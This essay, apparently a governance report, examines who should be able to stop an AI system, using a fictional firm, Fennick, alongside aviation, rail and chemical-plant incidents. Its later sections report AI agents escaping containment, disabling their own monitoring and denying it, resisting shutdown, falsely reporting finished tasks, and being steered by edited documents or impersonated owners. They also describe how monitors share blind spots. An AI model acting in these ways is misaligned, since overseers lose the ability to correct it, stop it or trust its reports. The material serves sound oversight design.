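There was good reason to bring in people with no stake in the first decision, because asking the same people to approve the repair would have repeated a weakness in the original approval. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that an international review found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to approve design changes. The review also found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the aircraft and that they knew too little about the flight control system involved in the crashes.

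The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, formally ended the American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on his own authority when he signed the order on 18 November 2020. But he could not sensibly sign until specialists had answered different questions about the software, the training and the design. A two-of-three vote would work poorly here, because two people who understand the software can't make up for having nobody who has checked the training. An AI company could similarly require separate confirmation that staff have fixed the fault, that the monitors work and that nothing remains from the earlier run. One named person would then decide whether to restart the system.

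After the order, airlines still had to modify each aircraft, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before returning the aircraft to service, and FAA staff inspected newly built aircraft individually. Other countries made their own decisions, and EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) set out the European agency's design review and conditions the following January. Anthropic's Fable 5 also returned in stages after a specific repair, though in 19 days.

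According to FLYING, an aviation magazine, victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and alleged that the FAA was too close to Boeing. Including FAA staff on the advisory board did not help answer that criticism, even if those staff had played no part in the original certification.

The 20 months of checks also did not find every fault. In April 2021, less than five months after the grounding ended, Boeing discovered a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power control unit. It recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying some of the aircraft and told the FAA the same day.

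## Why do people with the power to stop fail to use it, and what should be automatic?

The riders who passed Steven McCluskey at Davis station in February 2026 needed no permission or skill to stop the escalator. According to Perez, riders walked by on the parallel staircase, two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The two who pulled at him were willing to help, but neither used the stop button.

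The transit authority then used its station screens to show riders where to find the buttons, as Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advised people to look for the buttons before stepping on. On 31 July the escalator caught a woman's clothing. The person ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH (2026).

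The campaign may not explain the rescue, because nobody has established whether the rescuer had seen it. The rescuer was also on the escalator, a few steps from the button, while McCluskey's passers-by were on the stairs.

Airline pilots have clearer rules and far more training, and they also tend to carry on. An approach is "unstable" if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it reaches a set height above the runway. Airlines tell pilots to abandon such a landing, climb away and try again, and pilots don't need permission from the ground to do this. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews climbed away from only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the other flights landed safely, so pilots came to see the rule as too cautious. Climbing away also uses fuel, takes time and carries risks of its own.

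In November 2014, staff at DuPont's pesticide plant in La Porte, Texas, responded to the alarms but misjudged the problem. While trying to clear a blocked pipe, they had let liquid methyl mercaptan into a vent system meant for waste gas. The US Chemical Safety Board found that workers opened the vents' drains, their usual remedy for high pressure, which released the chemical inside the building. Some of the four people who died had gone in to help their colleagues.

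### Reasons for holding back

More alarms would probably not have saved the workers at La Porte, because they already had an explanation for the ones they heard. Someone who had not spent the night working on the blocked pipe might have questioned that explanation. Information can also fail to reach the person who would understand it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team had noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

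Other people see the danger but doubt it is their place to act. In 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, in New South Wales, and the train sped up until it left the track, killing seven people. The guard had an emergency brake and didn't use it. Investigators thought a railway culture that put the driver in command had made it harder for the guard to intervene.

People also wait for one another. In a well-known experiment from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, 31 per cent did. If five real listeners had each acted independently at that lower rate, the chance that at least one reported it would have been

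1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Four extra listeners would not have made help more likely. This also fits a study of street conflicts that Perez cites, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. Somebody usually helps, but a company can't assume that a larger group will respond more reliably. An alert should go to one named person, then to a second if the first doesn't answer.

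Fear of blame also encourages people to wait. Someone who stops a system by mistake is easy to identify, while responsibility for a missed stop is usually spread among everyone who saw the same screen. Customers complain about a needless stop by the next morning, but the harm from a missed one may take weeks to appear.

Commercial pressure adds to that fear, and fatigue makes it harder to resist. The La Porte release happened on a night shift, at about the hour when Marta was trying to reach Fennick's director. The timing is a good reason to settle difficult questions during the day, though it doesn't prove that tiredness caused the mistake. A good example of settling a question in advance is OpenAI's rule that responders should pause an activity when they cannot rule out danger. An engineer who follows it at three in the morning doesn't have to defend a personal judgement about whether the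 danger was real.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's reports instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without the aid.

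The effect also occurs with tools other than gauges. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

In 2022 the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what most of these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security that helps agencies adopt flawed systems. Critics call an overseer in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and then to submit the plan to public review.

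Green's criticism applies most directly to officials who correct an algorithm's decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Deciding whether to pause an agent that has started opening accounts is simpler. Still, Fennick could easily meet Green's demand for evidence by planting faults in a test system and counting how many the night shift caught.

London Business School reports that one of its academics similarly thinks people who quickly approve large volumes of automated decisions are not controlling them. Overseers need enough time, information and authority to intervene.

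On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment, and neither a person nor an automatic system stopped it promptly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took a further two and a half hours for a member of staff to end the run by hand.

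It isn't clear why nobody stopped the run sooner. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the software would stop it, which would be a clear case of automation bias. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the message. An alert system could keep paging people until independent evidence, such as network traffic, confirms that the model has stopped.

### Should the person who stops a system work for the team that sells it?

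Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at Adobe, says most companies can't name the person with authority to shut down a harmful model. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Wallace argues that ethics officers and governance councils can usually only advise, and that the decision belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe instead gives every AI system a named owner and has a central steering committee with escalation authority. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation, so that whoever can refuse a deployment doesn't report to whoever benefits from it.

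The essay includes no survey, so its claim about most companies rests on Wallace's experience. It also describes no case in which Adobe's arrangement stopped a system, so it is better evidence that a large company can organise itself this way than that doing so prevents harm. The argument about incentives is still sound, because a manager who loses a bonus when a system goes offline has a reason to interpret every ambiguous alarm as harmless.

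Independence also has drawbacks. The product team often knows best whether odd behaviour is dangerous, and a separate team that gains nothing from the product may stop it too readily. A committee is also a poor choice for an emergency. "Escalation authority" would have helped Marta at 3:10 on a Sunday morning only if someone on duty could use it.

A company can get most of the benefit without moving its engineers. Joel could remain an engineer at Fennick and have the power to pause an agent, as long as his bonus doesn't depend on keeping it running and the head of security, rather than the head of sales, reviews his pauses. People outside the product team should make the decisions that can wait until morning, such as whether to restart the agent or change the rules for stopping it.

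Sometimes the conflict of interest is with a supplier. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that banks generally get their AI from other firms, so the ability to act is often outside the bank. A bank's independent risk officer may have full authority to order a stop but no way to carry it out, unless the contract requires the supplier to respond.

### Protection for the person who acts

Wallace includes job security among the things someone needs to say "we are shutting this down", but the law provides only part of that security. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or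 a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Connecticut has also passed protections for employees who report risks at frontier AI developers.

The Californian law would not protect Marta. Fennick does not develop frontier models, and an invoice agent that opens file-sharing accounts falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects disclosures, so an engineer at a frontier company who pauses a profitable system and tells nobody outside the company might have to argue that the pause was itself a kind of report.

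Companies therefore need a rule of their own. Fennick could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest pause within written limits, even if it turned out to be needless. Malicious pauses would still be misconduct, just as London's railway byelaws fine only people who use an emergency device without reasonable cause. Managers should also examine any year in which nobody on the night shift paused anything, since the year might have been quiet or the staff might be afraid to act.

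Training helps less than one might hope. Pilots regularly use simulators to practise abandoning a landing, but the instructor has often already made it obvious that they must, so they learn the manoeuvre without much practice in deciding to use it. A useful drill for an AI company would start with unclear evidence and a customer who insists that nothing is wrong. Some drills would be false alarms, so that the company could measure missed and needless stops together. There is little direct evidence that such drills make people more willing to stop a real system, so the company should compare the results with how staff respond to real alerts.

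### Automatic trips

Chemical plants don't rely on courage or training for their most urgent stops. They use an automatic trip, which works roughly like this:

1. A sensor measures something dangerous, such as the pressure in a vessel.
2. At a first limit, an alarm tells the operator, who may be able to correct the problem.
3. At a higher limit, a controller separate from the one that normally runs the plant closes a valve or stops a pump without asking anyone.
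4. The equipment stays in that state until a person resets it.

Designers often make valves close if the controller loses power, so that a broken safety system stops the process. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle.

A company should automate a stop when harm could arrive before people can prevent it. The time people need is

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop.

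In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert. Its responders may then take 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and OpenAI says Control Room halts model output within 35 seconds after that, for a total of about 46 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents took 29 minutes on 11 July to go from uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face to sharing that company's credentials with one another. These figures come from different systems and incidents, but they suggest that a diligent responder who used the full 30 minutes could act too late. If the stop followed the alert automatically, the total would be about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

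Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy a machine should have in software security: the consequences of an action, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily they can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. By these criteria, Fennick should let software suspend a single agent's credentials for an hour, but be much more reluctant to let it cut off the hospital's entire account, because an attacker who discovered the trigger could set it off on purpose. People should make the decision to restart, because a restart is what an attacker would want.

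### OpenAI's plan for tiered responses

OpenAI is moving towards automatic stops in stages. The table shows what it had described by the end of August 2026.

| Situation | Response | Status in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring finds concerning activity | Notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes | In use |
| The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary | Page staff at any hour; they may end the experiment, and should pause it if they can't rule out danger in 30 minutes | In use |
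| Nobody answers the page | Terminate the evaluation after a short period | In development |
| Severe issues | "Fully autonomous shutdown procedures" | End goal |

In most on-call systems, the dangerous activity keeps running if nobody answers the page. The third row would correct this serious flaw while keeping people involved when they are available. A company with few staff at night could adopt this step before trusting software to make the whole decision.

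OpenAI also plans to set severity thresholds for training runs, which would separate misbehaviour that needs immediate containment from problems that its researchers can correct during the run or before the next one. These thresholds need precise definitions. Too broad a definition of "severe" would interrupt research constantly, while too narrow a definition would leave people to judge the cases they have the least time to consider.

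Outsiders can't yet judge which shutdown decisions OpenAI should automate. The company told two House Democrats that it was building automated shutdown but declined to give them the logs of the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

Axios reports that Anthropic has focused more on whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. That priority is reasonable, because an automatic shutdown is only as reliable as the monitor that triggers it.

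### When the monitor and the agent share blind spots

Many AI monitors are themselves language models, sometimes from the same family as the agent they watch. Ghanem warns that such models may fail on the same cases. The warning concerns models that write, defend and test software, but the arithmetic also applies to an agent and its monitor. If b is the probability that the agent misbehaves on a given task, and t is the probability that the monitor would miss it, then

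share of tasks with undetected misbehaviour = average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the agent tends to go wrong on the same tasks where the monitor tends to miss it.

Suppose half of Fennick's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent misbehaves on 1 per cent of easy tasks and 9 per cent of hard ones. The monitor misses 10 per cent of the misbehaviour on easy tasks and half of it on hard ones. On average, the agent misbehaves on 5 per cent of tasks and the monitor has a 30 per cent miss rate. If the two rates were unrelated, 150 tasks in 10,000 would involve undetected misbehaviour, but the actual number is 230 because both rates are higher on hard tasks.

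Fennick can test for this by planting faults evenly across both kinds of task. The monitor would miss 30 per cent of the planted faults but 46 per cent of the agent's own. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 1.5, and anything above 1 means the monitor and the agent tend to fail together. Ghanem notes that researchers have measured this overlap between pairs of models but have not yet tested it across all three roles in software security.

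A simple rule can avoid some shared blind spots. A program that cuts off any agent contacting an unapproved address doesn't evaluate the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't prevent the cutoff. It will miss harm that an agent does through approved addresses, so a company would still want the language model.

### Permission that expires

Some proposals go further than an automatic trip and stop the system unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. One is the chip-licensing idea from the Center for a New American Security. According to Axios, the think tank says versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Axios adds that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

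A company could try the idea on a smaller scale. If Fennick's shift leader had to renew the invoice agent's permission every eight hours, there would be 1,095 renewals a year. Forgetting one in 200 would cause five or six needless stops. Allowing one missed renewal before the agent stopped would nearly eliminate these if lapses were independent, but they may well not be, since a shift leader who is ill may miss two in a row. The change would also let the agent run for up to 16 hours after the last renewal.

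The greater danger is that shift leaders will renew the permission out of habit. The train at Waterfall had a foot pedal that was supposed to apply the brakes if the driver became incapacitated, but investigators found that the weight of an unconscious driver's legs could hold it in place. A shift leader who clicks "renew" without looking provides little more protection. Fennick could require a fresh result from a monitoring test before each renewal, so that the permission depended on evidence about the system as well as on someone being there to renew it.

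### Who should control the automatic stop?

Ghanem argues that even where machines check one another well, people still have three functions: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for the outcome, and halting it as a last resort. When the stop is automatic, deciding what the system is supposed to do means setting the threshold that triggers the stop. Whoever controls that threshold has most of the power to stop the system, even if they do nothing during the incident itself.

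The product team has the data to propose a threshold but shouldn't make the final decision, because a slightly higher limit always means fewer angry customers. At Fennick, Omar, the risk officer, could approve thresholds in advance with technical advice from Lena. Any on-call engineer could tighten a threshold alone during an incident, while loosening it would take Omar and a second person. The tighter setting should lapse after a few days unless Omar confirms it. Otherwise each incident would leave the limit a little lower, until the agent stopped so often that staff looked for ways around the automatic shutdown.

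Bypasses need similar treatment, since suspending a monitor has the same effect as setting its threshold impossibly high. The engineer who wants to do the maintenance should request the bypass, and someone on duty from another team should approve it. The approval should name the monitor, the reason and an end time. A person should watch the system directly during the bypass, and anyone should be able to end it early. When the time runs out, software should restore the monitor automatically, which would have protected Fennick when the engineer forgot on Friday. If the work overruns, the monitor may trip the system, but that is a small drawback.

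No AI agent should be able to grant or extend a bypass. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Somebody also has to answer for false trips. If Fennick blames the engineer on call, that engineer is held responsible for a limit that someone else chose, and will soon want the trip switched off. The person who approved the limit should answer for it, and should report missed stops as well as needless ones. If only needless stops were recorded, people would keep raising the limit.

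Fennick could agree with the product team on a yearly allowance of, say, twelve hours of needless downtime. If false trips caused more than that, Omar would have to explain whether the company should improve the monitor, accept the extra downtime or loosen the limit. The trip would stay on while he did so, and Marta and Joel would keep a manual stop for anything the trip missed.

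## How might an AI agent influence or impersonate the people in these roles?

Fennick's manual stop works only if Marta and Joel believe something is wrong. Much of what they know about an agent comes from its own reports, and an agent with a mailbox can write to either of them. An AI system could affect decisions about stopping it in four ways.

| Route | What it might look like at Fennick | Most exposed role |
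| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | The agent gives Omar a long, fluent account of why it opened the file-sharing accounts | Restart approvers, who have time to question the system and a reason to do so |
| Pressure | The agent warns Marta that a halt will leave the hospital's suppliers unpaid | Whoever orders the stop, often alone and at night |
| Shaping the evidence | The agent reports that it has closed the accounts, but they are still open | The verifier, and the analyst who watches the dashboards |
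| Impersonation | A message in Priya's name tells Joel to restore the agent's access | Whoever carries out orders, because the job is to act on someone else's word |

If training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, it may argue against an interruption simply because the task is unfinished, even if it isn't plotting anything. A criminal who wanted the agent to keep running could also use an AI system to influence or impersonate the people in these roles, so Fennick needs much the same safeguards in both cases.

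### Persuasion

Omar might reasonably ask the agent why it opened eleven file-sharing accounts, but the risk is that its answer would be very convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI, without knowing which it was.

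Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human.

The AI's lead over human debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up.

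Omar should be harder to persuade than these participants, who were discussing politics with a stranger in a paid survey. He would know the system and could check its logs, but his knowledge may not help him much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but a restart approver usually has to decide within hours or days.

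### Pressure and threats

Marta is alone and has less time than Omar, so she is easier to pressure with guilt or a false deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, about two-thirds of whom talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the experiments on public policy, another AI model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

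When the researchers told Gemini to use these tactics, at least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of its replies. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the figure was still 8.8 per cent. On policy questions, the version told to manipulate was not significantly more persuasive than the other, and across the study, frequent use of these tactics did not reliably predict success. Fennick could train Marta to recognise a guilt trip, but the training wouldn't protect her from a wrong argument made calmly.

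AI agents seem to make threats only rarely in ordinary settings. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions. When a scenario offered an opportunity for blackmail, the agents took it 0.3 per cent of the time.

In scenarios that gave agents a motive to resist shutdown, they took a risky action 15.8 per cent of the time. That action could be something other than refusing to stop, such as leaking data or deceiving a colleague, so the figure does not measure how often agents refused to stop. The average across all motives was 20.9 per cent, and the highest rate was 26.0 per cent, when a risky shortcut would save effort.

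These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in the real world. Language models wrote the scenarios, each with a temptation to commit a particular kind of misconduct, and another model judged the results. Estimating how often Fennick's agent would misbehave would also require knowing how often it encounters such temptations at work. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier red-teaming study by Anthropic relied on a small set of hand-crafted scenarios. Such scenarios can show that a model is capable of a behavior, but they are even less useful for estimating how often it occurs.

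### Shaping the evidence

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone.

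The researchers went looking for these case studies, so the cases don't show how often agents make false reports. A false report may also be a mistake rather than a lie. The difference matters little to the verifier, because a system that is still running does the same damage either way.

Perez argues that the law should specify who may decide to stop a system and whose knowledge counts in that decision. At Fennick, staff could treat the agent's account of its own behaviour as a lead to follow up, but never as proof that the agent has stopped or is safe to restart.

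### When two approvers count as one

Suppose Priya and Omar must both approve a restart, and each reads the same AI-written summary of the incident. If the summary leaves out the file-sharing accounts, both will probably approve. The form will show two signatures, but the same error influenced both, so in effect only one judgement supports the restart. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Priya and Omar may therefore not realise that they both relied on it.

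Sharing information may make people more likely to make the same mistakes. According to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no more errors than those who had not. The teams may not have formed at random, so seeing the forecasts may not fully explain the difference between teammates and forecasters on different teams.

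An increase of that size would matter little at Fennick. If Priya and Omar each wrongly passed one unsafe restart in ten, independently, both would pass it 1 per cent of the time, and multiplying that by 1.15 gives 1.15 per cent. But if both simply adopted the conclusion of a summary that was wrong one time in ten, the figure would be 10 per cent, and the second signature would add no protection.

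AI advice can also make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which people who had AI assistance during the task were right 76 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for those without it. A score measuring their common errors fell from 47 to 26, probably because the AI corrected mistakes that many people were making. This is a good reason to let approvers use AI tools, as long as the tools are accurate and the system under review can't influence them.

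Some evidence also supports keeping human judgement separate from the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. In one, a person saw the AI's advice before making a final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. The separate method was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points but needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

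It was also about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. Those cases matter most to Fennick because an agent or an attacker may have misled the AI on purpose. Fennick should therefore require both human approvers even when the AI agrees with the first, and adopt only the practice of having people judge before they see the AI's advice.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) shows that a record with two names can hide whether one person copied the other, and that logging each person's first judgement reveals this. Priya and Omar could each enter a provisional decision and a reason on the approval form before the software shows them the summary or each other's answer. This would take a few extra minutes per restart.

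### Why an AI agent is not a second person

Suppose Priya, tired of routine requests, lets an AI assistant use her login to deal with them. Omar asks for a restart and the assistant approves it. The software records a request from Omar and an approval from Priya, although only Omar has thought about the decision. A login shows that an account approved something, which until recently was a fair sign that its owner had approved it too.

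The case against counting such an agent rests mostly on argument, but one test by Shapira and colleagues shows what could go wrong. A researcher persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with him in an online document that he could keep editing. He later added invented holidays, including a security test day on which the agent was to try to make other agents shut down, and it tried. He also added a list of banned members, and the agent then removed people from the chat server, including some of the project's researchers.

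Anyone who could edit one document could use the agent's administrative powers to attempt wrongful stops and to cut off other people's access. The agents weren't always this easy to steer, and one rejected more than fourteen variations on a fake administrator command. But a restart approver also has to withstand the kind of attack that succeeded.

An AI reviewer may still notice an error that a tired colleague would miss. Fennick could give the reviewer its own account, clearly labelled as a machine's, and let it object to a restart. Its approval shouldn't count towards the quorum, because it may share the blind spots of the agent under review and because nobody can hold it responsible for a bad decision.

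### Impersonating someone with authority

Criminals have long sent emails in a manager's name, and AI has made it cheap to tailor each one to its reader. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people at a university who knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Emails that AI personalised from public information had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for generic AI emails and 4.1 per cent for generic ones written by people. Personalising an email cost about three cents.

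Emails that people had personalised by hand did better still, at 24.2 per cent, though the researchers sent only 100 of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of 101 people, found instead that fully automated emails and those by human experts both reached 54 per cent, against 12 per cent for a control group. The difference between 10 and 54 per cent shows how much these rates depend on the setting. Joel would also probably think harder about restoring an agent's access than about clicking a link. But an attacker who can write to everyone on the rota may need only one success.

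A phone call is not much safer. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners correctly judged fakes from the most convincing kinds of voice generator only 61 to 66 per cent of the time. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that a light memory task did not generally make listeners worse at spotting fakes. This is mildly reassuring for an engineer who takes a call while busy, but an emergency is more distracting than a memory task.

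False orders can stop a system as well as keep it running, and the one deceived may be the agent itself. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher on the chat service Discord changed their display name to that of an agent's owner, Chris. The agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name as proof of identity.

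Shapira and colleagues write in one place that the agent complied with a request to shut down, and in another that it began preparing to shut down. It also deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

A more suspicious agent would not necessarily be better. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to stop requests inserted into records of agents at work. In the 63,000 main tests, the models could use a tool to check that a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

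The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a false stop request in a file or database result. The table gives the results for a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine request, with a signature check | Failed to obey a genuine request, without one | Obeyed a false request, without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
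| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey forged ones. Qwen ignored every forgery but failed to obey nearly half of the genuine requests. Adding the check made six of the seven models obey genuine requests more often. The table can't show how many forgeries the check would catch.

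In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had verified the signature on the request. Some models' replies gave finishing the work first as the reason. Without the signature check, most of the models that failed to stop carried on without registering a refusal. Joel should therefore not rely on a message asking the agent to stop, and should cut off its credentials or its server whatever it replies.

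### What each defence costs

Marta's best defence against persuasion and pressure is to pause the agent before hearing its explanation. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage depended on making many claims quickly, and an agent can't use that advantage to talk her out of a pause she has already made. Some pauses will be needless, including a few that one honest sentence from the agent would have prevented. The method also doesn't suit a system that is dangerous to halt suddenly.

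The pause also only delays the explanation, because Omar must still consider it before a restart. Fennick could limit the agent to one written page and give Omar that page after he has examined the records. This would remove the AI's advantage in speed and volume, but the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Omar's records should be independent evidence, such as the hospital's cloud bill, the network traffic logs and the file-sharing site's own list of accounts. Fennick would have to pay to collect and store them, and would need someone with the skill to read them. Raw logs take a long time to read, so staff will be tempted to have an AI summarise them, which brings back the problem of the shared summary. Records of what a system has done also can't show for certain what it will do after a restart.

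Checking an order over a separate channel is the main protection against impersonation. If Joel receives a message telling him to restore access, he should ring Priya on the number in the company directory or have her confirm with a hardware key. Czybik and colleagues likewise favour technical controls, including multi-factor authentication, over relying on people to recognise a fake. Their preference is justified, since the university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

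A restart can wait until Priya answers the phone, but an urgent stop can't. Joel could therefore pause the agent on any plausible request from a colleague and check who sent it while the agent is paused. An impostor could then cause only a short interruption. For orders that go directly to an agent, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such IDs.

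None of these checks can establish that Priya is right or acting freely. The men coerced into opening the Northern Bank's vault were its real keyholders, and Priya will still pass every identity check if an agent has persuaded her.

Having approvers question the system together might help with that, because an agent could not then give each of them a different story. The evidence for this is thin. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only one-to-one conversations, so their work doesn't show whether a pair is harder to persuade. In the display-name case, the impostor succeeded only after moving to a private channel without the earlier history. This is only a hint, because the agent lacked the history in that case, rather than a human approver.

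Joint sessions take up two people's time, would delay a restart, and are impractical for a stop at three in the morning. Two people in the same conversation may also start to make the same mistakes, as the forecasting teams did. Priya and Omar should therefore write down their provisional decisions before they question the agent, and keep a transcript. If either changes their mind, a colleague can find the claim that persuaded them and check whether it was true.

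## What would a workable division of roles look like in an AI company?

Suppose Fennick has grown to 300 employees and runs invoice agents for forty hospital groups. The division of roles below is a proposal for a company of that size. Most of its parts have some support in published guidance, but nobody has tested them together. The names and costs are fictional.

| Role | Pause one agent | Cut off a whole customer | Carry out stops and approved restarts | Confirm that a stop worked | Approve a restart | Approve a bypass |
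| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty officer | Alone | Alone, if no incident lead answers within ten minutes | Pauses only | No | No | No |
| Incident lead | Alone | With the agreement of the duty officer or engineer | No | No | No | No |
| Executing engineer | Alone, on any plausible request | No | Yes | No | No | No, but may request one |
| Independent verifier | No | No | No | Yes | No, but the panel needs the verifier's report | No |
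| Restart panel | No | No | No | No | Two of three members | No |
| Bypass custodian | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, with an end time |
| Auditor | No | No | No | No | No | No, but reads every log |

Any employee, contractor or customer may recommend a stop, and anyone on duty may end a bypass early. A pause suspends the credentials that Fennick gave the agent and puts its invoices in a queue, where the hospital's staff can handle urgent ones by hand.

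### The officer who may pause alone

The duty officer is awake and at a screen, and can pause an agent without anyone's permission. The role is similar to that of the safety officer in the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use to organise a response. An incident commander directs the operation, and the safety officer watches for hazards. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's job description, *Safety Officer* (2021), gives that officer "emergency authority to stop unsafe actions at any time".

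The safety officer's independence depends on the law. ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, explains that under federal rules for hazardous-material emergencies, the safety official may override the incident commander and suspend or end the operation when people are in imminent danger. Where no such law applies, the officer's authority comes only from the system's doctrine, and the commander delegates it, according to EMSI's *Ask an Expert*, a column for emergency responders. The commander may also have heard about the risk beforehand and accepted it. According to a FEMA course, the commander and supervisors are ultimately responsible for safety.

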